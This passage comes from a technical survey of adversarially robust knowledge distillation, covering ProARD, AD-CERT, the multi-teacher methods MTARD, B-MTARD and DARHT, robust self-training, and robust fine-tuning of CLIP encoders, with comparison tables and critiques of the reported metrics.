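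It is less clear whether a teacher still helps when the student trains on generated images. The most direct evidence so far comes from Maroto and colleagues, who trained a WideResNet-28 student on generated images and found that it still beat its teacher by three points. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that ADR, which uses a moving average of the student as the teacher, gains robustness with synthetic data but loses clean accuracy. The paper's own method uses a diffusion model's internal representations as an extra training signal and improves robustness without losing clean accuracy.

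A WideResNet-28 has about three times as many parameters as a ResNet-18, so these results may not carry over to small students. A direct test would be to train a ResNet-18 or MobileNetV2 on the same generated images with and without a teacher.

### ProARD: many students from one training run

Each new student normally needs a full training run. At the speeds measured in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting*, 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 take about 11 hours with ARD, 18 with RSLAD, 41 with SAAD and 163 with AdaAD. A company that supports fifty kinds of device, each with its own limits on computation, might need fifty such runs.

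Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, instead train one large network that contains many smaller ones. The small networks share their weights with the large one, which also serves as their teacher. Training has four stages:

1. Train the full-size network with TRADES for 300 epochs.
2. For 120 epochs, sample students with narrower layers and train them with RSLAD's loss.
3. For another 120 epochs, also vary the number of layers.
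4. For a final 120 epochs, also vary the width of the middle layer inside each block.

With three options for each setting, a ResNet-based version contains more than 10¹⁹ possible students. When Mousavi and colleagues sampled students of all sizes from the start, even the best had about 13 points less clean accuracy than a ResNet-50 trained with TRADES. Using the four gradual stages instead raised the best clean accuracy by 13 points and the best robust accuracy by 14. For a MobileNet-based version, the improvements were 10 and 5 points.

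To choose a student for a particular device, Mousavi and colleagues measure the accuracy of 2,000 students and train a small network to predict accuracy from a student's architecture. The predictions are typically off by about 0.7 points. An evolutionary search then uses these predictions to find a good student within a given limit on the number of arithmetic operations. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-20.

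| Dataset | Architecture | TRADES | RSLAD | ProARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 84.7% / 52.6% | 86.0% / 52.6% | 87.0% / 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV3 | 80.0% / 48.6% | 81.2% / 50.5% | 80.6% / 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 54.6% / 25.8% | 55.3% / 26.5% | 60.1% / 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV3 | 53.4% / 27.2% | 54.9% / 28.7% | 55.3% / 27.8% |

ProARD is more robust than RSLAD on CIFAR-10 but less robust on CIFAR-100. Its students have somewhat more parameters than the networks trained separately, about 25% more for MobileNetV3 on CIFAR-10. The evaluation did not include AutoAttack, so these results cannot be compared with the retention figures above.

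Mousavi and colleagues report that for fifty devices, ProARD uses a sixtieth of the compute that RSLAD does, which would be less than RSLAD uses to train a single student. This is hard to reconcile with the training schedules, since ProARD takes 660 epochs in total and RSLAD usually takes 300 per student. Counting epochs alone, the saving for fifty devices is about 23-fold. The sixtyfold figure may include the compute used for RSLAD's separate teacher.

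### Certified robustness

AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certified accuracy gives a lower bound. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a program called a verifier proves that no perturbation within the ball changes a correct prediction.

Adversarially trained networks are very hard to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* ran a leading verifier on the first ten test images for each of its adversarially trained teachers, and the verifier certified none of the images within 1,000 seconds. The paper's method, AD-CERT, uses such a teacher to train a student that a verifier can verify.

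#### How AD-CERT works

AD-CERT adds interval bound propagation (IBP) to distillation. IBP calculates a range that must contain every output the network could give within the ball:

1. Replace each pixel value with the interval from ε below it to ε above it.
2. For each layer in turn, calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, given the intervals from the layer before.
3. At the output, compare the lowest possible logit for the correct class with the highest possible logit for every other class. If the correct class still wins, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction.

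Interval bound propagation (IBP) often gives wider intervals than necessary. Suppose two units copy the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two units as independent. These errors build up from layer to layer, so a network has to be trained specifically to keep the intervals tight.

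The AD-CERT loss is

(1 − α) · KL(T(x) || S(x')) + α · L_IBP

L_IBP is the cross-entropy between the hard label and the worst-case logits that the intervals allow. The first term is ARD's distillation term at temperature 1, and x' comes from a PGD attack on the student. The teacher adds only one forward pass per batch.

As in ARD, the soft labels do not push the student towards unlimited confidence, which may make this loss smoother.

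The weight α controls the trade-off. In tests on Tiny-ImageNet with α between 0.0005 and 0.05, lowering α raised clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply as the intervals became too loose.

#### How much the teacher helps

MTL-IBP is the closest method to AD-CERT that has no teacher. It has the same form but uses hard labels on the attacked images. CC-DIST also uses a robust teacher, but it matches internal features instead of class probabilities. The table gives results for seven-layer networks. AD-CERT's teacher and student have the same architecture, so the distillation does not make the network smaller.

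| Dataset and radius | Teacher, AutoAttack | AD-CERT, AutoAttack | AD-CERT, certified | MTL-IBP, certified | CC-DIST, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 64.41% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 35.41% | 35.52% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 27.73% | 27.88% |

AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than MTL-IBP's. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raises clean accuracy from 35.97% to 40.06%, but on CIFAR-10 clean accuracy changes by less than a point. On MNIST, AD-CERT beats the best earlier method by at most 0.03 points.

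AD-CERT improves certified accuracy only slightly, but it gives a much more precise estimate of robustness than an attack alone. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the student's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%. However, certification at this radius comes with much lower clean accuracy, 53.69% for the student compared with 73.55% for its teacher.

The paper also compares AD-CERT with CC-DIST using the same teacher and settings, and finds that AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 1.1 to 5.4 points higher. However, CC-DIST scored up to 4.8 points lower in these runs than in its original paper. Compared with those original results, AD-CERT leads by at most half a point, and CC-DIST has higher clean accuracy on both datasets. Adding RSLAD's clean-image term to AD-CERT lowered certified accuracy by 0.6 points on average and raised clean accuracy by 0.4.

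Architecture can matter more than a teacher. SortNet, whose design limits how much its outputs can change when the input changes, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without a teacher, 4.6 points more than AD-CERT. At the smaller radius of 2/255, it reaches only 56.94%, eight points less than AD-CERT.

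## Two teachers: one for clean accuracy, one for robustness

A student trained by a robust teacher inherits the teacher's lower accuracy on clean images. The TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 that teaches many CIFAR-10 students scores 84.92% on clean images, while ResNet-56, a far smaller network, scores 93.18% after ordinary training. ResNet-18 students trained with RSLAD reach about 84%, ten points less than a ResNet-18 with ordinary training. Several methods therefore add a second teacher trained only on clean images.

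### MTARD: a teacher for each kind of input

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, gave each teacher only the inputs it handles well. In their method, MTARD, a clean teacher T_c labels the clean image and a robust teacher T_r labels the attacked one:

(1 − α) · KL(T_c(x) || S(x)) + α · KL(T_r(x') || S(x'))

As in ARD, x' comes from a ten-step PGD attack that maximises the student's cross-entropy with the hard label. The clean teacher, which has 0% accuracy under PGD, labels only clean images.

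The two terms conflict because the same weights produce both S(x) and S(x'). Suppose the first of three classes is correct, T_c(x) is (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) and T_r(x') is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A student that is perfectly stable under attack might output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on both images. The gradients on its logits are then

- clean: S(x) − T_c(x) = (−0.26, 0.17, 0.09)
- attacked: S(x') − T_r(x') = (0.2, −0.1, −0.1)

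The clean term raises the first logit and lowers the other two, while the robust term does the reverse. To match both teachers, the student would have to drop its confidence from 96% to 50% within 8/255 of the image. The clean teacher also relies on fragile patterns that an attacker can reverse, so imitating it more closely tends to make the student easier to attack.

In MTARD's ablation, two teachers with fixed, equal weights did poorly. MTARD therefore adjusts the weights during training.

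### The two controls in B-MTARD

*Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) extends the method to B-MTARD, which balances the teachers' temperatures as well as the loss weights.

The temperatures matter because a confident teacher starts with a larger loss. An untrained student that gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C has a loss of

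KL(T || S) = log C − H(T)

where H is the entropy. In the example, this is 0.91 for the clean teacher and 0.07 for the robust one, so the clean teacher would dominate early training. If both teachers' labels had the same entropy, the two losses would start out equal.

Raising a teacher's temperature τ always raises the entropy of its labels, unless all its logits are equal. Differentiating the entropy of the softmax gives

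dH/dτ = Var(z) / τ³

where Var(z) is the variance of the teacher's logits, weighted by its probabilities. The method therefore only needs to know whether the entropy is too high or too low. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, give the rule as

τ_c ← τ_c − 0.001 · sign( H(T_c(x)) − H(S(x)) )

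τ_r ← τ_r − 0.001 · sign( H(T_r(x')) − H(S(x')) )

In this form, the student's entropy is the reference for both teachers. The teachers' entropies match each other only if the student is about equally confident on clean and attacked images.

The second control, which MTARD already had, compares how far each loss has fallen since the start of training. Let R_c and R_r be the current clean and robust losses, each divided by its value on the first batch. The weight on the robust loss becomes

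w_r ← 0.025 · R_r / (R_r + R_c) + 0.975 · w_r

and the clean loss gets the remaining weight, 1 − w_r. If the relative losses stay constant, w_r settles at R_r / (R_r + R_c), so the loss that has fallen less gets more weight. The factor of 0.025 averages this over roughly the last 40 updates.

This control equalises progress but not the size of the losses. If the clean loss has fallen from 2 to 1 and the robust loss from 0.5 to 0.25, both weights tend towards one half, but the clean term contributes four times as much as the robust term. Matching the entropies helps by making the starting losses more similar.

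### One balancing step in numbers

Suppose both temperatures are currently 2, which gives the teacher outputs used above. The student outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on the attacked one.

| | Teacher's entropy | Student's entropy | New temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.19 | 0.80 | 2.001 |
| Attacked image | 1.03 | 0.94 | 1.999 |

The clean teacher's labels become slightly softer and the robust teacher's slightly sharper. The clean teacher would need a temperature of about 5 to match the student's entropy on this image. The temperature rises by 0.001 per update, so reaching 5 takes 3,000 updates, or about eight passes through CIFAR-10 with batches of 128.

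For the weights, suppose the clean loss has fallen from 1.6 to 0.4 and the robust loss from 0.8 to 0.4. The relative losses are 0.25 and 0.5, so the target for w_r is 0.5 / 0.75, or 0.667. Starting from 0.5, one update gives

w_r = 0.025 · 0.667 + 0.975 · 0.5 ≈ 0.504

After 100 such updates, w_r would be 0.65. The two losses are now equal, but the robust loss gains weight because it has fallen less.

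### Clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls

MTARD's main measure is weighted robust accuracy, the average of clean accuracy and robust accuracy under a given attack. The next table compares both two-teacher methods with RSLAD, using results from the MTARD paper and *CIARD*. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and their average.

| Dataset | Student | RSLAD | MTARD | B-MTARD |
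|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 83.99% / 53.94% / 68.97% | 87.36% / 50.73% / 69.05% | 88.20% / 51.68% / 69.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 83.20% / 53.25% / 68.23% | 89.26% / 44.16% / 66.71% | 89.09% / 47.56% / 68.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 58.25% / 31.19% / 44.72% | 64.30% / 24.95% / 44.63% | 65.08% / 28.50% / 46.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 59.01% / 30.19% / 44.60% | 67.01% / 25.14% / 46.08% | 66.13% / 28.47% / 47.30% |

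B-MTARD has the highest average of clean and robust accuracy in all four settings, but RSLAD is always the most robust. With MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, B-MTARD gains 5.9 points of clean accuracy over RSLAD and loses 5.7 points of robust accuracy, so the average rises by only 0.1. MTARD loses nine points of robust accuracy in the same setting. The MTARD paper also selected the checkpoints with the highest weighted robust accuracy, which favours this measure.

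MTARD's largest reported gains are under Square Attack. Its MobileNetV2 student scored 79.73% on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.11% for RSLAD. This version of the attack seems to have been weak, because RSLAD's ResNet-18 student scored 72.1% under it, while Zi and colleagues had measured 57.90% under Square Attack for the same method and architecture. *CIARD*, which reports similar figures, allowed the attacker only 100 queries per image.

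*CIARD*, which also keeps training its robust teacher, tries to reduce the conflict between the teachers. When the clean teacher misclassifies an attacked image, an extra loss term pushes the student's output away from the clean teacher's. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 0.67 points higher than with B-MTARD, but PGD accuracy is only 0.02 points higher. On CIFAR-100, both *CIARD* students are slightly less robust than B-MTARD's.

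### Does the weighted measure hide a loss of robustness?

Weighted robust accuracy can be high even for a network with no robustness. In the MTARD paper, an ordinary ResNet-18 scores 75.18% on clean CIFAR-100 images and 0% under PGD, so its weighted robust accuracy, the average of the two, is 37.59%. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 scores 56.16% and 21.18%, which gives 38.67%, only about one point higher.

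Takahashi and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b) for accuracies a and b, which is zero if either accuracy is zero. They also tested B-MTARD under AutoAttack. The table gives their results with a ResNet-18 student and both kinds of average.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Weighted | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 83.40% | 47.76% | 65.6% | 60.7% |
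| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 83.51% | 49.75% | 66.6% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | RSLAD | 83.40% | 51.49% | 67.4% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | B-MTARD | 89.52% | 45.12% | 67.3% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 56.21% | 25.48% | 40.8% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 57.37% | 24.94% | 41.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | RSLAD | 58.05% | 28.39% | 43.2% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | B-MTARD | 65.25% | 23.06% | 44.2% | 34.1% |

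The paper prints a harmonic mean of 62.91% for RSLAD on CIFAR-10, the same as for ARD, but the two accuracies give 63.67%.

The weighted measure obscures a substantial loss of robustness. B-MTARD has the highest weighted score on CIFAR-100, yet it is less robust than plain adversarial training on both datasets. Testing with PGD also understates the loss. On CIFAR-10, B-MTARD's accuracy is 5.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while RSLAD's is 3.2 points lower.

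The right measure of accuracy depends on how many images an attacker alters. Weighted robust accuracy is the accuracy to expect if half of the images have been altered. On CIFAR-10, B-MTARD makes fewer errors than RSLAD if the attacker alters less than about 49% of the images. Below about 10%, an ordinary ResNet-18 with 94.57% clean accuracy makes fewer errors than either. If an attacker can alter any image that matters, robust accuracy is the relevant measure.

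The balancing itself seems to favour the clean teacher. Takahashi and colleagues added B-MTARD's two controls to their own two-teacher method, which otherwise gives the attacked images a fixed weight of 0.9. Clean accuracy rose from 84.02% to 86.77%, and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 51.89% to 47.14%. The controls equalise progress on the two tasks, but they don't ensure a good compromise between clean accuracy and robustness.

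Some single-teacher methods achieve a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. With a ResNet-18 student, Park and Min's DGAD was 5.5 points more accurate than B-MTARD under AutoAttack and only 1.9 points less accurate on clean images, although the two methods used different teachers and training recipes. SAAD-C also recovers clean accuracy without a second teacher.

### Robust teachers with different architectures

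A second teacher can also be robust but make different mistakes from the first. Adversarial examples made against one network often fool others with a similar architecture, but less often fool those with a different one. *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (Deng, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) argues that if an attack on the student fools one teacher, a teacher with a different architecture may still provide a good label. Their method, DARHT, usually combines a convolutional network with a vision transformer.

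The student has a separate output for each teacher to train, in addition to its own prediction, which it learns from hard labels. Each training image is clean or attacked with equal probability. The weight of teacher j is

w_j = exp(−CE_j) / Σ_k exp(−CE_k)

where CE_j is that teacher's cross-entropy with the correct label. Since exp(−CE_j) is simply the probability that teacher j gives the correct class, teachers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 get weights of two thirds and one third.

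Deng and colleagues measured transfer by attacking the student on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images that all the teachers classified correctly. Of the examples that fooled the student, 46.48% transferred to the teachers when both teachers were ResNets, 49.81% when both were vision transformers, and 39.58% when one was a wide ResNet and the other a transformer. The ResNet teachers had fitted over 99% of their training images, far more than the mixed pair, so architecture may not account for the whole difference.

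A second comparison is stronger evidence because its teachers had more similar training accuracy. Its ResNet-18 students trained on CIFAR-100. APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD.

| Robust teachers | Clean accuracy | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Two wide ResNets | 63.6% | 20.1% |
| Two vision transformers | 63.8% | 21.0% |
| One of each | 65.4% | 22.9% |
| Two of each | 67.1% | 24.3% |

The mixed pair beat both matched pairs on clean and attacked images. Using different adversarial training methods for the two teachers helped less, adding 0.7 points of accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10.

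This seems to contradict *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting*, which found that students became more robust when more of their adversarial examples transferred to the teacher. But the two papers define transfer differently. Deng and colleagues count examples that make the teacher answer incorrectly, while *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting* counts those that noticeably shift its output, even if its answer stays correct. A teacher that becomes less confident but stays correct would do well on both measures.

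DARHT's advantage over other distillation methods is again mostly in clean accuracy. These are the CIFAR-100 results with a ResNet-18 student:

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | APGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 57.91% | 31.19% | 30.52% | 29.48% |
| MTARD | 64.27% | 24.95% | 24.06% | 28.25% |
| DARHT | 66.98% | 27.90% | 24.70% | 29.94% |

DARHT is 3.3 and 5.8 points less robust than RSLAD under the two white-box attacks, but half a point more robust under Square Attack. The paper's headline improvement of at least 3.66% on CIFAR-100 under APGD is a relative increase. Weighted robust accuracy rises by 1.6 points, from 44.22% to 45.84%.

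On Tiny-ImageNet, DARHT beat the other two distillation methods on both clean and attacked images, with 48.20% clean accuracy and 20.45% under APGD. Deng and colleagues retrained those two methods with DARHT's settings, which may not have suited them. LAS-AT, an adversarial training method without a teacher, was more robust than all three, at 21.96%.

DARHT's evaluation did not include the full AutoAttack. Its student also uses Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and averages several predictions. If dropout stays on during testing, the randomness can weaken attacks that do not account for it. *MMT-ARD* (2025) applies teams of teachers to vision-language models.

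### Matching the features of both teachers

Takahashi and colleagues add a clean teacher to information bottleneck distillation (IBD), a method with one robust teacher. The information bottleneck principle says that a network's internal representation Z of an image X should keep what helps to predict the label Y and discard the rest:

maximise I(Z; Y) − β · I(X; Z)

I denotes mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is very hard to compute for a neural network, so IBD replaces the first term by cross-entropy with the teacher's soft labels, and the second by a penalty on the difference between teacher and student features. Learned attention weights determine how strongly each student layer must match each teacher layer.

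Two versions use a clean teacher. In double distillation, the clean teacher labels the clean images, but the student matches only the robust teacher's features. In joint distillation, the student also matches the clean teacher's features on clean images. The table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, for ResNet-18.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| IBD, one teacher | 83.62% / 51.78% | 58.28% / 29.04% |
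| Double distillation | 84.08% / 51.69% | 59.09% / 28.26% |
| Joint distillation | 84.02% / 51.89% | 59.45% / 28.79% |

The clean teacher raises clean accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points and lowers robustness by at most 0.8 points, a much milder trade-off than B-MTARD's. But joint distillation's harmonic mean is only 0.2 points above IBD's on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 points above it on CIFAR-100, and training takes about 1.5 times as long.

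The smallest students benefit least from joint distillation. Compared with IBD, it raised a 21-million-parameter student's clean accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.2. For a one-million-parameter student, clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.7. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that a larger student can learn more from two very different teachers.

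### Robust self-training: a standard teacher for new images

A standard teacher may be more useful for labelling new images than for relabelling the training set. This is the approach of robust self-training, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* analyses. It has two stages:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled images.
2. Train a second model adversarially on the labelled images and on a large set of unlabelled ones, using the standard model's predictions as their labels.

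The theory concerns linear regression, where the standard model's labels are real-valued outputs, the counterpart of soft labels. It starts from the fact that adding correctly labelled data can make a model worse. Suppose the true function has weights of 1 and 0 on two inputs, and the training data reveal nothing about either. A method that prefers small weights will choose (0, 0). Now add the point (1, 1), whose correct label is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0.5, 0.5), so the first weight moves closer to its true value but the second moves further away. If the inputs have variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75.

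Robust self-training also uses weights that add up to 1, but chooses the pair whose predictions on typical unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard model's. That pair is about (0.91, 0.09), and the error falls to 0.09.

The paper's Theorem 2 proves that a model trained with robust self-training never has a larger standard error than the standard model, and that its robust error equals its standard error. Robust self-training moves the standard model to the nearest function that satisfies every constraint imposed by the data and the robustness requirement. The true function also satisfies these constraints, so in linear regression the move cannot take the model further from it. The theorem assumes noiseless labels, unlimited unlabelled data and perturbations that never change the correct answer.

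On CIFAR-10, the experiments used 500,000 extra unlabelled images and a WideResNet-28-10. The robust figures are for a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust consistency training | yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
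| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Unlike MTARD, robust self-training greatly improves both clean and robust accuracy. Robust consistency training uses the same extra images but only trains the model to give stable predictions on them, without labels from a standard model. Its small gain over TRADES suggests that the standard model's labels matter as well as the extra images.

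These networks are much larger than a ResNet-18, and the method needs a large supply of suitable images. Al-Najjar and colleagues used only the original training set, and gained mainly clean accuracy from a standard teacher. Their ResNet-18's accuracy also varied somewhat less across the CIFAR-10 classes than it did with TRADES. The standard deviation between classes was 6.9 points on clean images, compared with 9.0 for TRADES, and 16.0 under AutoAttack, compared with 17.0.

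## Distilling robustness from large pretrained and vision-language models

A vision-language model can sort images into any classes a user describes in words, whereas the teachers discussed so far use a fixed list of classes. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training two networks together on 400 million images and their captions. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a phrase. Training made the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions.

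To classify an image with CLIP, a user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP calculates the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and each description's embedding, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Dividing the similarities by a small temperature and applying the softmax function gives class probabilities, which can serve as a soft label. For example, similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 at a temperature of 0.01 give probabilities of 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%.

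A student distilled from CLIP has a harder task than a CIFAR student. It should stay accurate and robust in zero-shot classification, that is, on datasets it never trained on, and its teacher is usually not robust. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested ViT-L/14, a large CLIP image encoder, on 13 such datasets and found an average accuracy of 73.1% on clean images and 0.0% under attacks of radius 2/255. Most experiments with CLIP use radii from 1/255 to 4/255, smaller than the usual 8/255 on CIFAR.

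The simplest defence, TeCoA, adversarially trains the image encoder with hard labels and keeps the text encoder frozen. When Schlarmann and colleagues applied it to ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.9% to 80.2%, but accuracy on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, fell from 77.9% to 50.1%. TeCoA compares images only with the descriptions of ImageNet's classes, so it can distort the images' similarity to other descriptions.

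### The original CLIP as an anchor

A frozen copy of the original CLIP can limit this distortion. FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, trains the image encoder to minimise

max over x' of ‖φ_S(x') − φ_T(x)‖²

Here φ_T(x) is the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image, and φ_S(x') is the new encoder's embedding of the attacked image. As in ARD, the student learns to match the teacher's clean-image output when given the attacked image, but FARE matches embeddings instead of probabilities. It uses no labels or class descriptions, so it does not favour any particular list of classes.

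Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an image's embedding moves by a distance d, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2d divided by the length of the longer of the two image embeddings. In the example above, the top class leads by 0.03, so it stays on top if no similarity changes by more than 0.015, which the bound guarantees only if the embedding moves by less than 0.75% of its length. The theorem explains why staying close to the original embeddings preserves zero-shot accuracy, but it is too loose to guarantee much robustness.

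The table gives average accuracy on the 13 zero-shot datasets for ViT-L/14 after two passes through ImageNet. The attacks are the first two of the four in AutoAttack.

| Training method and radius | Clean accuracy | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
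| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE is about seven points more accurate than TeCoA on clean images. The two are similarly robust at the training radius, but FARE trained at 2/255 is 6.5 points less robust than TeCoA when the attack is larger. TeCoA is also more robust on ImageNet because it learned from ImageNet's labels. The gap there is 11 points at 4/255 when both methods are trained at that radius.

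The new encoder can replace the original one in larger systems without further training. LLaVA is a language model that receives images through CLIP's encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to make LLaVA output an exact sentence of the attacker's choice. At a radius of 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with FARE trained at that radius. But FARE lowered LLaVA's score on clean images from 115.5 to 102.4 on a standard measure of caption quality. When the attacker only tried to spoil the caption, LLaVA scored 40.9 with FARE and 3.1 with the original encoder.

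#### PMG-AFT: anchoring the probabilities

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, match class probabilities instead of embeddings. Their method, PMG-AFT, has the loss

CE(S(x'), y) + α · KL(T(x') || S(x')) + β · KL(S(x) || S(x'))

with α = β = 1. The first term is TeCoA's loss, the second uses the original CLIP as the teacher, and the third is the self-distillation term from TRADES. Wang and colleagues print both KL terms with the attacked student's output first. Taken literally, that is a different loss, which mainly penalises the student for giving probability to classes that the target rules out.

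The teacher is not robust, but it still labels the attacked image. Student and teacher start as the same network, so at first an image that fools one fools the other. The second term therefore cannot teach robustness then, but it keeps the student close to the original CLIP. The ablation fits this reading. It used ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP encoder, fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet and tested on 16 datasets at 1/255.

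| Loss | Average clean accuracy | Average accuracy under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First term only (TeCoA) | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| With the original CLIP as teacher | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| With the TRADES term as well | 55.72% | 32.04% |

The teacher raises clean accuracy by 11 points but robustness by only 1.5. The TRADES term raises robustness by 3.6 points but lowers clean accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also tried matching embeddings by squared distance, as FARE does, but accuracy was much lower, at 38.32% on clean images and 22.90% under attack. This doesn't necessarily contradict FARE's success, because FARE takes its target from the clean image, while PMG-AFT takes it from an attacked image that may fool the teacher. PMG-AFT also trains on hard labels.

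#### Clean accuracy or robustness?

FARE preserves more clean accuracy than PMG-AFT but is less robust. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two after training on ImageNet at radius 1/255, measuring clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-10 at the same radius.

| Dataset | Original CLIP | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE | FAP |
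|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.69% / 1.15% | 34.89% / 18.89% | 36.12% / 21.43% | 48.79% / 14.00% | 55.15% / 22.33% |
| Caltech101 | 85.66% / 14.67% | 71.68% / 55.51% | 75.45% / 61.08% | 80.95% / 50.74% | 87.38% / 66.13% |
| Oxford Pets | 87.44% / 1.04% | 62.12% / 38.35% | 65.88% / 41.18% | 79.37% / 31.07% | 80.02% / 43.85% |
| Stanford Cars | 52.02% / 0.02% | 20.91% / 8.76% | 25.44% / 11.65% | 38.68% / 6.75% | 39.52% / 10.57% |

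*Text-Guided Attention is All You Need* (2024) found the same trade-off. On average, PMG-AFT scored about 14 points higher than FARE under attack and 13 points lower on clean images.

FAP, in the last column, is a prompt-tuning method, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra input vectors called prompts. Prompt distillation trains such prompts using an ordinary CLIP's outputs as soft labels. FAP looks better than fine-tuning on most of these figures, but the fine-tuned baselines may be weak. TeCoA trains on ImageNet's labels, yet here it lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by 25 points, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by five points with a larger encoder.

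Liu and colleagues' method also trains only small added modules, with a KL term that pulls the prediction on an attacked image towards the prediction on the clean image. It reaches 65.96% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 58.42% under the same PGD-10 attack. But each prediction combines 32 randomly altered versions of the image, and a ten-step attack may be too weak to test such a defence. PGD-10 can overestimate robustness even without randomness. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, undefended CLIP averaged 17.38% accuracy under PGD-10 and 1.74% under AutoAttack.

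Changing the training data can also help preserve zero-shot ability. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) adversarially trains ViT-B/32 on web images and their captions, as in CLIP's original training, and reports an average robust accuracy of 35.61% at 1/255. Extra loss terms on the embeddings and logits of attacked images raise this to 38.39%.

### A CLIP of another architecture as the teacher

A student that starts as a copy of its teacher also has the teacher's weaknesses. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, found that CLIPs with different architectures share far fewer weaknesses. They made adversarial examples against one CLIP with PGD-10 at 1/255 and tested another CLIP on them. ViT-B/32 lost no more than 20% of its performance on several datasets. On examples made against ViT-B/32 at 4/255 and 8/255, the other CLIPs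 kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy. ALIGN, a non-CLIP vision-language model, lost at most four points on seven datasets.

Fu and colleagues call this proxy adversarial robustness, but it is only resistance to transferred attacks. Ordinary CLIPs have almost no defence against an attacker who has their weights and can attack them directly. The teacher is useful in a narrower way, because it usually labels the student's adversarial examples correctly. The PeerAiD experiments showed that this alone does not make a good teacher.

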